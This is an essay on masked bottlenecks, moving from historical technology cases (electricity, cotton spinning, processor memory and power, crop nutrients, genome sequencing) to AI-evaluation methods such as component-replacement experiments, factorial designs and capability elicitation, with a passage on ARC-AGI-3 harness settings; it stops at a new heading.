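The other limit was political. Since 1882, British law had tied electricity supply to the boundaries of local government. A station with a range of a mile seldom had to cross those boundaries. In 1888 Sebastian Ferranti built a station at Deptford, outside London, to send out current at 10,000 volts and light a million lamps. He needed customers in many districts, but London's local authorities preferred to keep their own small networks. Hughes reports that early in the twentieth century greater London still had 65 electrical utilities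 and 70 generating stations, using 10 different frequencies. The engineers' professional body complained about boundaries "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". The boundaries were already on the map when Ferranti planned his station, so his backers could have compared them with the area he meant to supply.

### Cotton

Crawford (2018) groups the many steps of textile production into preparation, spinning and weaving. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which lets a weaver send the thread across the loom by pulling a cord. Weavers who adopted it worked faster, and spinners could not supply them with enough yarn. Inventors responded with James Hargreaves's spinning jenny in about 1764, Richard Arkwright's water frame in 1769 and Samuel Crompton's mule in 1779. The historian Harold Catling estimated that an Indian hand spinner needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds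 of cotton, while a worker with a power-assisted mule of the 1790s needed about 300.

Weaving then became the limit again. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but early models worked badly, and for decades manufacturers increased output mainly by employing more hand weavers. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 by 1833.

Anyone could have predicted the yarn shortage by comparing how much yarn a spinner made in a day with how much a faster loom would use. But people seem to have acted only after the shortage appeared. In 1761, for example, the Society of Arts in London offered a prize for a machine that could spin six threads at once. Some men from Manchester may have predicted the later shortage of weavers. Cartwright recalled, after that shortage had occurred, that they had told him in 1784 that the new mills would spin more cotton than anyone could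 find weavers for once Arkwright's patent expired.

Rosenberg calls such accounts of English cotton virtually obligatory, but they oversimplify the history. Lewis Paul patented a machine for spinning with rollers in 1738, before many cotton weavers had adopted Kay's shuttle, so the yarn shortage caused by the shuttle cannot have been the only reason to mechanise spinning.

### Processors

A processor often has to wait for data from main memory. Designers reduce the waiting with a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, calculated the average time to fetch a piece of data as

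t_avg = p × t_c + (1 − p) × t_m

where p is the chance that the data is in the cache, t_c is the cache's access time and t_m is main memory's. They assumed that the cache took one processor cycle, that main memory took four, and that 99% of requests found their data in the cache. The average was then 1.03 cycles, so slow memory hardly mattered.

Processor speed was improving by about 80% a year and memory speed by about 7%. If both trends continued, the average memory access would take 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. Because at least a fifth of the instructions in most programs use memory, once the average passed five cycles, memory alone would determine how long a program took, and a faster processor would not help. Wulf and McKee expected this "wall" in less than a decade. On their figures, doubling the speed of main memory would have cut the average from 1.03 cycles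 to 1.01 in 1995, but from 8.25 to 4.62 in 2005.

Others had worried about memory before Wulf and McKee. Kruger (2008) traces the concern to John Backus, who complained in 1977 of a bottleneck between processor and memory. Slides by McKee (2003) quote a 1989 warning from John Ousterhout that memory bandwidth was likely to limit future machines. *STREAM Benchmark Author McCalpin Traces System Balance Trends* (Trader, 2016) reports that by 1991 the speed of arithmetic was clearly a poor guide to performance in many applications. Wulf and McKee added a date for when the gap would matter, and admitted that they had "known" about the diverging trends without understanding how soon that would be.

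The predicted date depended on the original paper's assumptions. *The Memory Wall Fallacy* argues that the paper's main fallacy was to assume a fixed chance that data will be missing from the cache. Processor speed also stopped growing at the assumed rate. The original paper's figures imply that by 2010 main memory would take nearly 10,000 cycles to respond. In real machines of that date it took a few hundred, partly because processors had run into a limit that the forecast left out.

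That limit was electrical power. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed why smaller transistors need not make a chip hotter. Halving a transistor's dimensions and voltage halves its capacitance and means it can switch twice as fast. Power varies with capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so each transistor uses ½ × ¼ × 2 = ¼ of the power. It also takes up a quarter of the area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

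The same paper pointed out an exception. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and this leakage doesn't shrink with the rest. To keep lowering the voltage, designers also had to lower the threshold at which a transistor switches on, and each cut of about a tenth of a volt multiplied the leakage roughly tenfold. Suppose leakage starts at 0.01% of a chip's power. After growing a hundredfold, it is still only about 1%, which few engineers would notice. If it grows a hundredfold again while the chip's other power use stays the same, it makes up half the total.

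By about 2004, designers could no longer lower the voltage fast enough to keep chips cool at ever higher speeds. Intel had expected its Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 gigahertz, but it cancelled a 4-gigahertz version in 2004 and never sold one faster than 3.8. Manufacturers turned to chips with several processors. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, had warned publicly that on existing trends chips would soon produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor. The heat problem was a reverse salient, in Hughes's sense, that people foresaw but could not counter quickly.

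Wulf and McKee were right that memory was falling behind processors, but the power limit slowed the growth in processor speed, so the gap did not widen as fast as they expected. A correct calculation about one masked bottleneck can still give the wrong date if another limit takes effect first.

### Crops

The rule that the scarcest nutrient limits growth dates from Liebig's time. In 1966, the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines released IR8, a short, sturdy rice that could make use of heavy fertiliser. Farmers who grew the new varieties usually added nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. Those fertilisers did little to replace the zinc that the harvest took out of the soil, so zinc could become the next limit.

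In the mid-1960s Y. L. Nene, a plant pathologist at Pantnagar in northern India, studied khaira, a disease that turned rice leaves rusty brown. He found that the plants lacked zinc and that spraying them with zinc sulphate cured the disease. Researchers soon recognised the same deficiency in other rice-growing countries. A soil that supplies enough zinc for two tonnes of rice per hectare may not supply enough for six. But some soils had too little available zinc even for ordinary rice, so higher yields explain the spread of the problem better than its first appearance. Heavy use of phosphate can also aggravate zinc deficiency, so the fix itself created part of the limit.

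Botanists had known since the 1920s that plants need zinc, and in the 1930s Californian growers were treating fruit trees that lacked it. An agronomist could have given two strips of rice plenty of the main nutrients, added zinc to only one, and compared the harvests. In a footnote, Rosenberg suggests that such problems took longer to solve in farming than in industry because a factory's engineers could interpret the trouble they saw, but few farmers had the training. Many farming problems had to wait for agricultural colleges and specialists in fields such as soil chemistry. A farmer looking at brown rice leaves would probably have suspected an infection.

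For much of the twentieth century, smoke from coal and oil supplied European fields with free sulphur. Britain's sulphur dioxide emissions fell from more than 6 million tonnes in 1970 to about 0.4 million in 2010. Farmers had also switched to more concentrated fertilisers that contained less sulphur. Oilseed rape, which needs a lot of sulphur, was among the first crops to become deficient, in the 1980s and 1990s.

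Cleaning the air removed a source of sulphur that few farmers had counted. Before the clean-up, the same crop on the same field would have had enough sulphur, so by the test used for the packers this was mainly a created bottleneck, even though the soil had long been poor in sulphur. Testing the old system with a bigger crop might not have revealed the shortage. A researcher could have found it by subtracting the expected fall in sulphur from pollution from the total supply and comparing the result with what the crop needed. In 1995 Steve McGrath and Fang-jie Zhao, of the Rothamsted research station in England, used soil and pollution data in this way to map the risk to British cereals. By then some farmers were already seeing the deficiency.

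### Genome sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001, $10,000 in mid-2011 and $500 in 2022. These estimates exclude most of the cost of interpreting the result. A person's genome differs from the standard reference at four to five million places, and a doctor looking for the cause of a rare disease may need to find the one or two responsible.

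Elaine Mardis, a genome scientist, described the problem of analysis costs in a 2010 article, "The $1,000 genome, the $100,000 analysis?", about five years before the cost of sequencing fell to $1,000. She could foresee the problem because laboratories were already analysing genomes and knew how many specialists it took.

Some of the links that researchers had reported between genetic variants and disease were wrong, and this problem stayed hidden for longer. Doctors compared patients' variants with databases of these links. In 2016 Monkol Lek and colleagues published data on the protein-coding genes of 60,706 people. On average, each person carried about 54 variants that the databases listed as causing disease. Many of these variants were far too common to cause the diseases listed.

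Before sequencing became cheap, a laboratory could check a suspected variant in perhaps 100 healthy people. Suppose that one person in 1,000 carries a variant that supposedly causes a severe disease affecting one in 100,000. The variant is much too common to be the cause, but there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 people carries it, so the false link would usually survive the check. Sequencing the whole genomes of 60,000 people would have cost $5.7 trillion at 2001 prices. Researchers might have suspected that databases of disease-causing variants contained errors, but they could not measure how many until the first limit, the cost of sequencing, was removed.

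### Which limits could people have found?

The table sorts the limits by the best evidence available before each one took effect.

| Class | Limits |
|---|---|
| Predicted in print | Slow memory; chip power; the cost of analysing genomes |
| Measurable but unmeasured | Weak lathe frames; too little yarn for faster looms; zinc in high-yield rice |
| Not measurable until the earlier limit was gone | Tesla's motor on lighting circuits; the number of false disease links in genetic databases |

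Several cases are hard to classify. Inventors knew that alternating current needed a motor, but this was common knowledge in the trade rather than a dated forecast. The prediction in Cartwright's story was made in conversation and written down later. London's boundaries were public and needed no measuring, but somebody had to connect them with Ferranti's plan. Researchers measured the threat to sulphur supplies only after the first deficiencies had appeared.

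The predictions in the processor entries also vary in usefulness. A company deciding what to build next needs to know both the cause of a limit and its date. Dennard's paper identified the physical cause of the power limit 30 years early but didn't say when it would take effect. Wulf and McKee gave a date for the memory limit, but they assumed a growth rate that didn't last.

For each of the measurable limits, people could either load the weak part directly or calculate the load from figures they already had. Giving extra fertiliser to a strip of rice, for example, reproduces a future farmer's conditions on a small scale. Neither method was possible for Tesla's motor or the genetic databases, because a realistic test required the thing that was missing.

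### What a fair sample would contain

Five case histories cannot show that people could find most masked bottlenecks early, even though measurable limits outnumber unmeasurable ones in the table. Rosenberg says of his own much longer list that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing".

This section includes these five cases because a second limit appeared in each. Historians have less reason to write about improvements that worked and exposed no new trouble, because they make duller stories. Rosenberg credits John Wilkinson's boring mill with making James Watt's steam engine commercially practical, because Watt needed accurately bored cylinders. He mentions no new limit that the mill exposed. Perhaps none appeared for years, or perhaps mentioning one did not suit his argument. Dennard scaling lasted for about 30 years before power limits ended it. Direct current's short range was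 never a problem for customers close to a station, and *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* reports that direct current kept an impressive share of electricity supply into the first two decades of the twentieth century.

Failed predictions are also missing from these case histories. Wulf and McKee wrote that every forecast in the previous thirty years of an end to the rapid improvement in computers had been wrong. One forecast was that the speed of light would limit machines built from separate components, but engineers then put the components on a single chip. They thought their own prediction was "probably wrong too". A historian who looks for early warnings of a limit that did appear will often find one, but will miss the warnings about limits that never appeared.

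Suppose engineers made 200 improvements, and a new limit followed within ten years in 60 cases. If someone had published a warning in 30 of those 60 cases, a historian who studied only them would conclude that people foresaw half of the limits. Now suppose people had also published warnings in 70 of the other 140 cases. Then 30 of the 100 warnings came true, but a new limit also followed 30% of all the improvements, so the warnings had no predictive value.

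Hindsight also makes the two strips of rice seem a more obvious experiment than they were, because zinc deficiency now has a name and a cure. In 1966 an agronomist would have had to choose zinc from a list that also included iron, manganese, copper, boron and sulphur, as well as pests, diseases and poor drainage. "Measurable" in the table means only that one test would have worked, even if nobody could have known which test to run. Testing every candidate would have cost much more, and most of the tests would have found nothing.

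A fairer study would select improvements before anyone looked at their consequences, for example by sampling at random from a given year's engineering journals. Researchers would follow each one for the same period and record whether and when another limit stopped further gains, and what people had published about that limit beforehand. They would include abandoned projects, since a second limit may have ended some of them before they left much of a record. Armourers' efforts to keep up with firearms ended this way, because the armour became too heavy. Rosenberg notes that a suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds even without the leg pieces, and by the middle of the next century most infantry wore nothing stronger than leather.

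Even this study would have trouble interpreting cases where no new limit appears in 20 years. The next limit may be much higher, or demand may never have grown enough to reach it, and the record would look the same either way, as in the packers' log. To tell these apart, the researchers would need tests in which somebody deliberately loaded the other parts, including tests that found plenty of spare capacity, which engineers seldom publish.

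## Experiments that replace one part of a system with a perfect one

To test an AI system that has several parts, researchers can correct one part's output by hand, or replace it with an answer they already know to be right, and let the rest of the system continue from there. This shows how the rest of the system performs without that part's errors. The method is called component replacement. Many papers call it an oracle experiment, an oracle being a source that always gives the right answer.

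The change in the final score estimates how much fixing the replaced part would improve the system today. The remaining failures are often more useful for finding masked bottlenecks, because later parts now receive cases, including hard ones, that used to fail before reaching them.

### Correcting an image-captioning system one part at a time

In 2011 Parikh and Zitnick replaced parts of computer-vision systems with people to measure how much each part's mistakes reduced the system's performance. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues developed this into a way to choose what to repair next. They studied a system that writes captions for photographs in three stages. A detector lists words for what the photograph shows, from a vocabulary of 1,000. A language model, which has no access to the photograph, combines the words into 500 likely captions. A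 reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks the best one.

Online workers first rated the system's captions for 1,000 photographs. They then corrected the output of one stage, the detector, for example by replacing "kite" with "umbrella" in its list. The researchers fed the corrected lists to the language model, ran the remaining stages as usual, and asked workers to rate the new captions. The researchers repeated this for each of the other two stages, and then for all three together.

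| Corrected stage | Photographs with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The reranker mattered more than the detector, although the designers had assumed that improving the detector would help most. The full round of corrections and ratings cost $1,850 and didn't require building a better reranker first.

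The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, and correcting everything together gained 29.1. Testing one stage at a time would therefore have predicted the combined gain closely, so the overall score showed little sign of masking.

Correcting only the objects in the detector's list raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, while correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1%. That loss of seven photographs in a thousand could be chance, but correcting both also did slightly worse than correcting objects alone. The language model often could not fit the right verb into a sensible caption, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, workers removed the word "computer" from the list for a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead.

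So the language model was a masked bottleneck for activity words, even though correcting it gained only 1.5 points. Workers could only remove ungrammatical or implausible captions, not write better ones, so the experiment measured the value of adding a filter to the language model. A language model that could describe unusual scenes might have gained much more.

For 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten that the reranker ranked highest, so choosing better from those ten could give satisfactory captions for at most 80.8% of the photographs. With all three stages corrected, the share with satisfactory captions exceeded 80.8%, presumably because the earlier corrections had put better captions on the list.

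### Why a null result clears nothing

Correcting one part of a system sometimes has no visible effect. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, tested an agent that invests in a simulated market and contains no language model. The market switches between regimes of good times, stagnation and crisis. A detector guesses the current regime, a generator uses that guess to produce 512 scenarios for the next period's returns, and an allocator chooses a portfolio to suit them. The simulator records the true regime, so Alzahrani could give it to the generator in place of the detector's guess.

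Alzahrani judged the agent by its Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility), which was normally about 0.56. Over 16 paired runs, perfect information changed the ratio by 0.041, with a 95% interval of ±0.153. Yet the detector was poor, recognising only 7% of crises in markets with more extreme swings.

The generator was the bottleneck. Even when it received the true regime, its scenarios reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between good times and crises, so most of the information never reached the allocator. Alzahrani then bypassed the generator and gave the allocator past returns from the true regime. The ratio was 1.14, compared with 0.47 for an agent that also knew the true regime but kept its generator, so the allocator could evidently use the information when it received it.

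A gain therefore locates a bottleneck, but a null result does not show that the part being tested is good enough. The detector may already be good enough, or the generator may be masking its faults, and the score would be the same in either case. Alzahrani records the question of the detector as "unresolved". Testing the detector's own guesses with the generator bypassed would help considerably to resolve it. If the agent then scored well below 1.14, the detector would be a masked bottleneck.

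The null result is still reasonable evidence that a better detector would do little for this agent as it stands, which is useful to a developer who has a month to improve it. But it doesn't show how much the detector will matter after somebody repairs the generator.

Noise can also hide a part that matters. The interval for perfect information runs from −0.11 to +0.19, so a gain of about a third over the agent's usual ratio is still possible. A test can also hide such a part if it leaves no room for the improvement to show. In a separate calculation, Alzahrani gave perfect information to an ideal investor. The information was worth 0.07 ± 0.08 when the investor could only switch between two fixed portfolios, and 0.28 ± 0.08 when the investor could hold a different portfolio in each regime.

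A part's own score can also be misleading. One repair to the generator made the regimes in its scenarios differ much more, to the point of exceeding the true difference, but the change in the Sharpe ratio was again indistinguishable from zero (0.075 ± 0.174).

*Alpha* (2026) reports a similar null result from robotics but draws a stronger conclusion from it. A language model and a scripted planner each directed a robot through the same 60 trials, many with faults in the robot's sensing or movement. The scripted planner served as the perfect version. Both planners succeeded in the same 33 trials. *Alpha* concludes that the language model has "zero intrinsic reasoning deficit" under such disturbances.

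The trials support only the narrower claim that better planning would not have helped under those conditions. In the other 27 trials even the scripted planner failed, so something other than planning was blocking success, and we can't tell from the results whether the language model's plans would otherwise have worked. If the physical faults were fixed, the language model might succeed in anywhere from 33 to all 60 of the trials.

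### Correcting several parts together

A tester can expose a masked part by correcting it together with whatever might be masking it. A factorial design tests every combination of corrected and uncorrected parts. Two parts have four combinations: neither corrected, only the first, only the second, and both. Each additional part doubles the number, because every existing combination must be run with and without the new correction, so ten parts need 1,024 combinations.

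Alzahrani used a factorial design to find out which of the generator's faults hurt performance. The generator passes the allocator each asset's average return, a measure of how the assets move together, and the scenarios themselves. The table shows how the Sharpe ratio changed when clean historical data replaced some or all of these inputs.

| Replaced with clean data | Change in Sharpe ratio (95% interval) |
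|---|---|
| How assets move together | −0.001 ± 0.001 |
| Average returns | +0.020 ± 0.206 |
| Scenarios | +0.079 ± 0.066 |
| Average returns and scenarios | +0.221 ± 0.160 |
| All three | +0.218 ± 0.164 |

A developer who corrected only the average returns would probably have given up on them. Correcting both the average returns and the scenarios produced more than twice the sum of the gains from correcting each alone. A masked limit should produce this pattern, but each combination had only six runs, and the interval for the extra gain from correcting both together includes zero.

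Agents built on language models vary a lot from run to run, so experiments on them need many more runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five features of an agent that had to operate specialist scientific software: the information it received, its use of written reasoning, the instructions to check its own work, its time limit and the model inside it. They ran each of the 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs. In 42% of cases, the same combination finished the task in some of its five runs but not others, so a comparison based on single runs could easily miss a real effect or find a false one.

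The experiment found effects that depend on combinations of these changes, although none of the changes installed a perfect part. On average, the time limit ranked fourth of the five features in importance. Yet extra time raised the scores of agents with the largest model. With the two smaller models, it let more runs finish but lowered their average score, perhaps because the agents spent the time on an approach that was not working.

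Testers can sometimes leave out combinations that don't make sense. *LUMINA* (2026) gave multi-turn agents a perfect plan, a perfect summary of the current situation, or a history with the old turns removed. Three such changes would normally make eight combinations, but an agent with neither a history nor a summary can't know where it is, so *LUMINA* ran only the other six.

A ladder, which makes one part perfect after another and keeps each change, takes even less work. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) starts with an agent that writes, retrieves and uses its own memories, then makes retrieval perfect, and then makes the written memories perfect too. The paper warns that a large jump in accuracy identifies the stage that changed as a candidate, not as the exact cause. The workshop shows why the order matters. If the owner perfects cutting and then packing, cutting seems to add 15 bags an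 hour and packing 5. If she perfects packing first, packing seems to add nothing and cutting 20.

Perfecting every part except one may be a better way to find masked bottlenecks. With unlimited cutting and sewing, the workshop would ship 55 bags an hour, which is the packers' limit. A system of ten parts would need 11 tests, including one of the unaltered system, instead of the 1,024 needed to try every combination of real and perfect parts. However, the tester needs a perfect version of nearly everything. The one real part also gets unusually clean work, so the experiment would miss problems that arise only when one flawed part feeds another.

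### Language-model agents with perfect memory or perfect evidence

Memory is a natural part to replace in a language-model agent, because much of it usually sits in files outside the model. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PraxisMemBench, a benchmark for assistants that serve one user over 25 sessions of work and daily life. Later requests leave out preferences and procedures that the user explained earlier, so the assistant has to remember them. For each kind of session, the table compares the best real memory system with a perfect one.

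| Kind of session | Success with the best real memory | Success with perfect memory |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from memory | 55.0% | 99.3% |
| Carrying out tasks with software tools | 37.9% | 83.9% |
| Producing documents and other files | 31.3% | 77.4% |

Memory was clearly the main constraint, but perfect memory exposed failures with another cause. The assistant still failed 16% of the tool tasks and 23% of the file tasks, although its results on the questions suggested that almost nothing was left to fix. Part of the difficulty was in applying the memories. On tool tasks, the assistant scored only about 90% on the requirements that depended on personal details, even when it was given those details. While memory was poor, no one could have told these failures from ordinary forgetting by success rates alone.

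An incomplete correction can be worse than none. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on planning puzzles, such as moving packages between airports. One task asked whether a given situation could ever occur. The researchers used a conventional planning program to list the facts that could become true, then gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with public weights, none, about half or all of that list, but never the answer itself.

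Accuracy was 55.4% with no list, 36.9% with the partial list and 70.0% with the complete one. The researchers had predicted that accuracy would rise steadily as they supplied more evidence. It probably fell with the partial list because the model treated a fact's absence from that list as a sign that the fact could never come true. A developer who tested a half-built version of this fix would have seen accuracy fall by 18.5 percentage points and might well have abandoned the approach, even though the complete version raises accuracy by 14.6 points.

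Irrelevant text of the same length made no detectable difference, so the length of the added text doesn't explain these changes. A false list cut accuracy by about 23 points. Gemma-4-12B, a smaller model from another developer, showed the same fall and rise.

The experiment also showed that the Qwen model could use a correct list but usually could not produce one. When the researchers asked it to write a program that would compute the list, its accuracy fell to 35.4%, mainly because the programs described the puzzles wrongly. Across all eight of the benchmark's tasks, the programs computed the right result for 325 of 1,040 puzzles, and the model's final answer was correct for all 325.

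Giving the model complete evidence hardly changed its accuracy on two related tasks. In one, it had to identify facts that every solution must pass through, and accuracy went from 53.8% to 52.3%. In the other, it had to name an action that could never be taken, and accuracy went from 6.9% to 10.0%. These null results are as ambiguous as Alzahrani's. A list of what can happen doesn't directly show what must happen, so it may have been the wrong kind of help for the first task. It should have helped more with the second, so the model may have had trouble with a later stage, such as working out what was missing from a long list.

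### Errors that lead to further errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models both the plan for a long task and the knowledge it required. Each model had a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns to reach that point.

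Even with perfect planning and knowledge, the models were still limited by how reliably they could carry out simple steps. Their accuracy on individual turns also declined during a run. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's record of its own earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the researchers put more wrong answers into the record, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for those models. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model that has seen its own mistakes becomes more likely to make others.

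Short tests can't reveal this weakness, because the model has little or no record to mislead it. An error rate from short runs will therefore understate the number of errors in long ones. Self-conditioning can't explain a run's first mistake, because the record contains no mistakes before then. Self-conditioning matters most in work where the agent is supposed to recover from mistakes.

The models in these tests answered directly. Sinha and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models that "think", or write out their reasoning before answering. These were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Thinking also allowed much longer calculations within a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

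Work in 2026 confirms the problem for at least some models. *LEAD* (2026) reports that small errors in simple steps accumulate over long tasks even when the model has the plan, and that the main remedy is to handle each step in isolation. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, with thinking switched off. The model numbered 400 records as it worked through them, and in 20 undisturbed runs it made no mistakes in 8,000 numbers. When Serval raised one number in the model's record by ten, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When Serval also put an exact reminder of the count before each later message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

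The 8,000 correct numbers were misleading in the same way as the packers' log. When Serval put irrelevant text before every record, the count was wrong in all 20 runs, but the text had no detectable effect on how the model handled individual records. The counter already had this weakness, but the original task demanded too little of the counter to reveal it.

Newer and much stronger models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs that simulate three-dimensional worlds in which one event sets off the next. In Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about a fifth as much on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra did much better in Codex CLI, another scaffold, where its scores stayed comparatively stable as the sequences got longer.

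This decline could occur even if earlier errors no longer made later ones more likely, because a constant error rate would lower scores on longer sequences, and the later steps may be harder to connect. A direct test would be to insert mistakes into a current model's record, as Sinha and colleagues did. Their results for thinking models suggest the effect may be weak in today's best systems, at least on simple arithmetic. But they also found it in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including one that simulates online shopping, so the problem may remain.

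### Where the method works and where it doesn't

Nushi and colleagues state that the system must have separate parts with clear inputs and outputs, and that people must be able to read what passes between those parts. The captioning system met both requirements because its stages exchanged lists of words and sentences. If a stage had instead output uninterpretable numbers, the workers could not have corrected them.

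The tester also needs a believable perfect version of the part. Alzahrani had one because the simulator recorded the truth, and Huang and colleagues had one because a conventional program could solve the puzzles. Nobody can supply perfect output for a part whose right answers are unknown, such as one that predicts which of ten untried experiments will succeed. Where a perfect version exists, it may be far better than anything a developer could build. Nushi and colleagues suggest feeding in only some of the human corrections, to imitate a realistic repair. This is worth doing because, as the dip with the partial list shows, half a correction may not have anything close to half the effect of a whole one.

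Replacing one part is hardest when the parts belong to a single trained network. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) divides a language-model agent into functions such as perception, memory, reasoning and action. It counts knowledge stored in the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, as part of the memory. A tester can replace the agent's files with better ones but has no comparable way to replace that knowledge without changing the reasoning.

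Huang and colleagues looked for separate parts inside Qwen3.5-27B. Their test results had suggested that planning draws on two distinct abilities, so they examined one layer for activity that tracked how much each puzzle required each ability. Of the layer's 5,120 units, 2,643 were more closely related to one ability and 2,317 to the other. Predictions from the 50 most closely related units were worse than those from the whole layer. These are only correlations, but they show no sign of a compact planning part that somebody could replace.

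Researchers therefore replace a function instead of a part, by putting the function's correct output in the prompt. The plan, the list of facts and the reminder of the count were all supplied this way. A gain still shows that the model can use something it could not reliably produce. A null result is even harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored or misread the help.

The added text can also disturb another function. In Serval's experiment, the model had to recognise repeated records as well as count them. Serval listed the codes of all earlier records before each new one, which gave the model the information it needed to spot a repeat. The error rate for recognising repeats fell by about half, but the list created a new bottleneck in counting, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs.

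Serval's first scoring program would have made such side effects hard to see. It gave each line of output a single label, and counting errors took priority over arithmetic errors. Once the count went wrong, every later line had a counting error, so the program recorded no arithmetic errors on those lines even if there were some. After an outside review, Serval scored each function separately and recalculated all the results.

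## What capability elicitation and separate ability scores can reveal

Testers who can't replace a part inside a trained network can still use capability elicitation to improve the conditions it works under. If the score jumps, the network already had an ability that the old conditions kept it from showing.

### Limits that lie around a model

The table lists the usual steps and the kind of limit that each can remove.

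| What evaluators change | Limit that the change can remove |
|---|---|
| Wording of the task and form of the answer | The model can do the task but misreads the request, or answers in a form the grader rejects |
| Tools, such as a way to run code | The model knows the method but makes slips when it works only in text |
| Memory handling | The model loses track of what it has already done or worked out |
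| Computation | The model has to stop too early, or gets only one attempt |
| Several copies working together | One copy has to do all the work and check it too |
| Further training on examples (fine-tuning) | The model has the skill but doesn't use it unprompted |

One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists most of these steps and adds that evaluators should have resources comparable to those of the people who might misuse the model. The assessment calls for more detail, such as how much computing power goes into fine-tuning. Refusals can also hide capability, because a model that declines a task gives no evidence of how well it could have done it. This is one reason Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want companies to publish test results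 from before and after they add safety measures.

Even small changes in a test's format can change a model's score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites one study in which reordering multiple-choice options moved accuracy by 13% to 75%, and another in which models did about 25 percentage points worse when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one. The higher score is not always the better measure of ability, because random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time and the options can contain clues to the answer.

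### Memory handling in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a clear example of how memory handling can hide a strength. The games have no instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize kept the official harness plain so that comparisons between companies would be fair.

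GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% in the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff read some of the model's games to find out why. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, which is the text it writes for itself before acting. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

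OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings changed. The new set-up kept the model's private reasoning and used what OpenAI calls compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

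The model was the same in both tests, so the extra 25 points came from the change in settings. OpenAI gives scores only with both settings off and with both on, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Keeping the reasoning might account for nearly all of the gain, or compaction might matter only once there is reasoning worth summarising.

*Evaluations and Measurement*, a digest of AI research, reports that ARC Prize called this "a real and useful result" but defended its plain harness, which gives every model the same observations, instructions and action limits so that developers can't fit the set-up to the test, on purpose or by accident. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He accepts general settings that any customer can switch on,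 provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a newer model on non-public games. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The "provider adapter" keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

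| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Better memory handling raised the score by about 80 points at low effort and about 36 at maximum effort. More thinking seems to have made up for some of what the model forgot. The score with no reasoning doesn't fit this pattern, but ARC Prize runs each test only once, so that may be partly due to chance.

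With the adapter, extra thinking made almost no difference, and the scores were already so close to 100% that they had little room to rise. Thinking may still matter, but the benchmark is now too easy to show it. A score of 98% shows that the model can handle games this hard, not whether it can handle harder ones.

### Scaffolds that add limits

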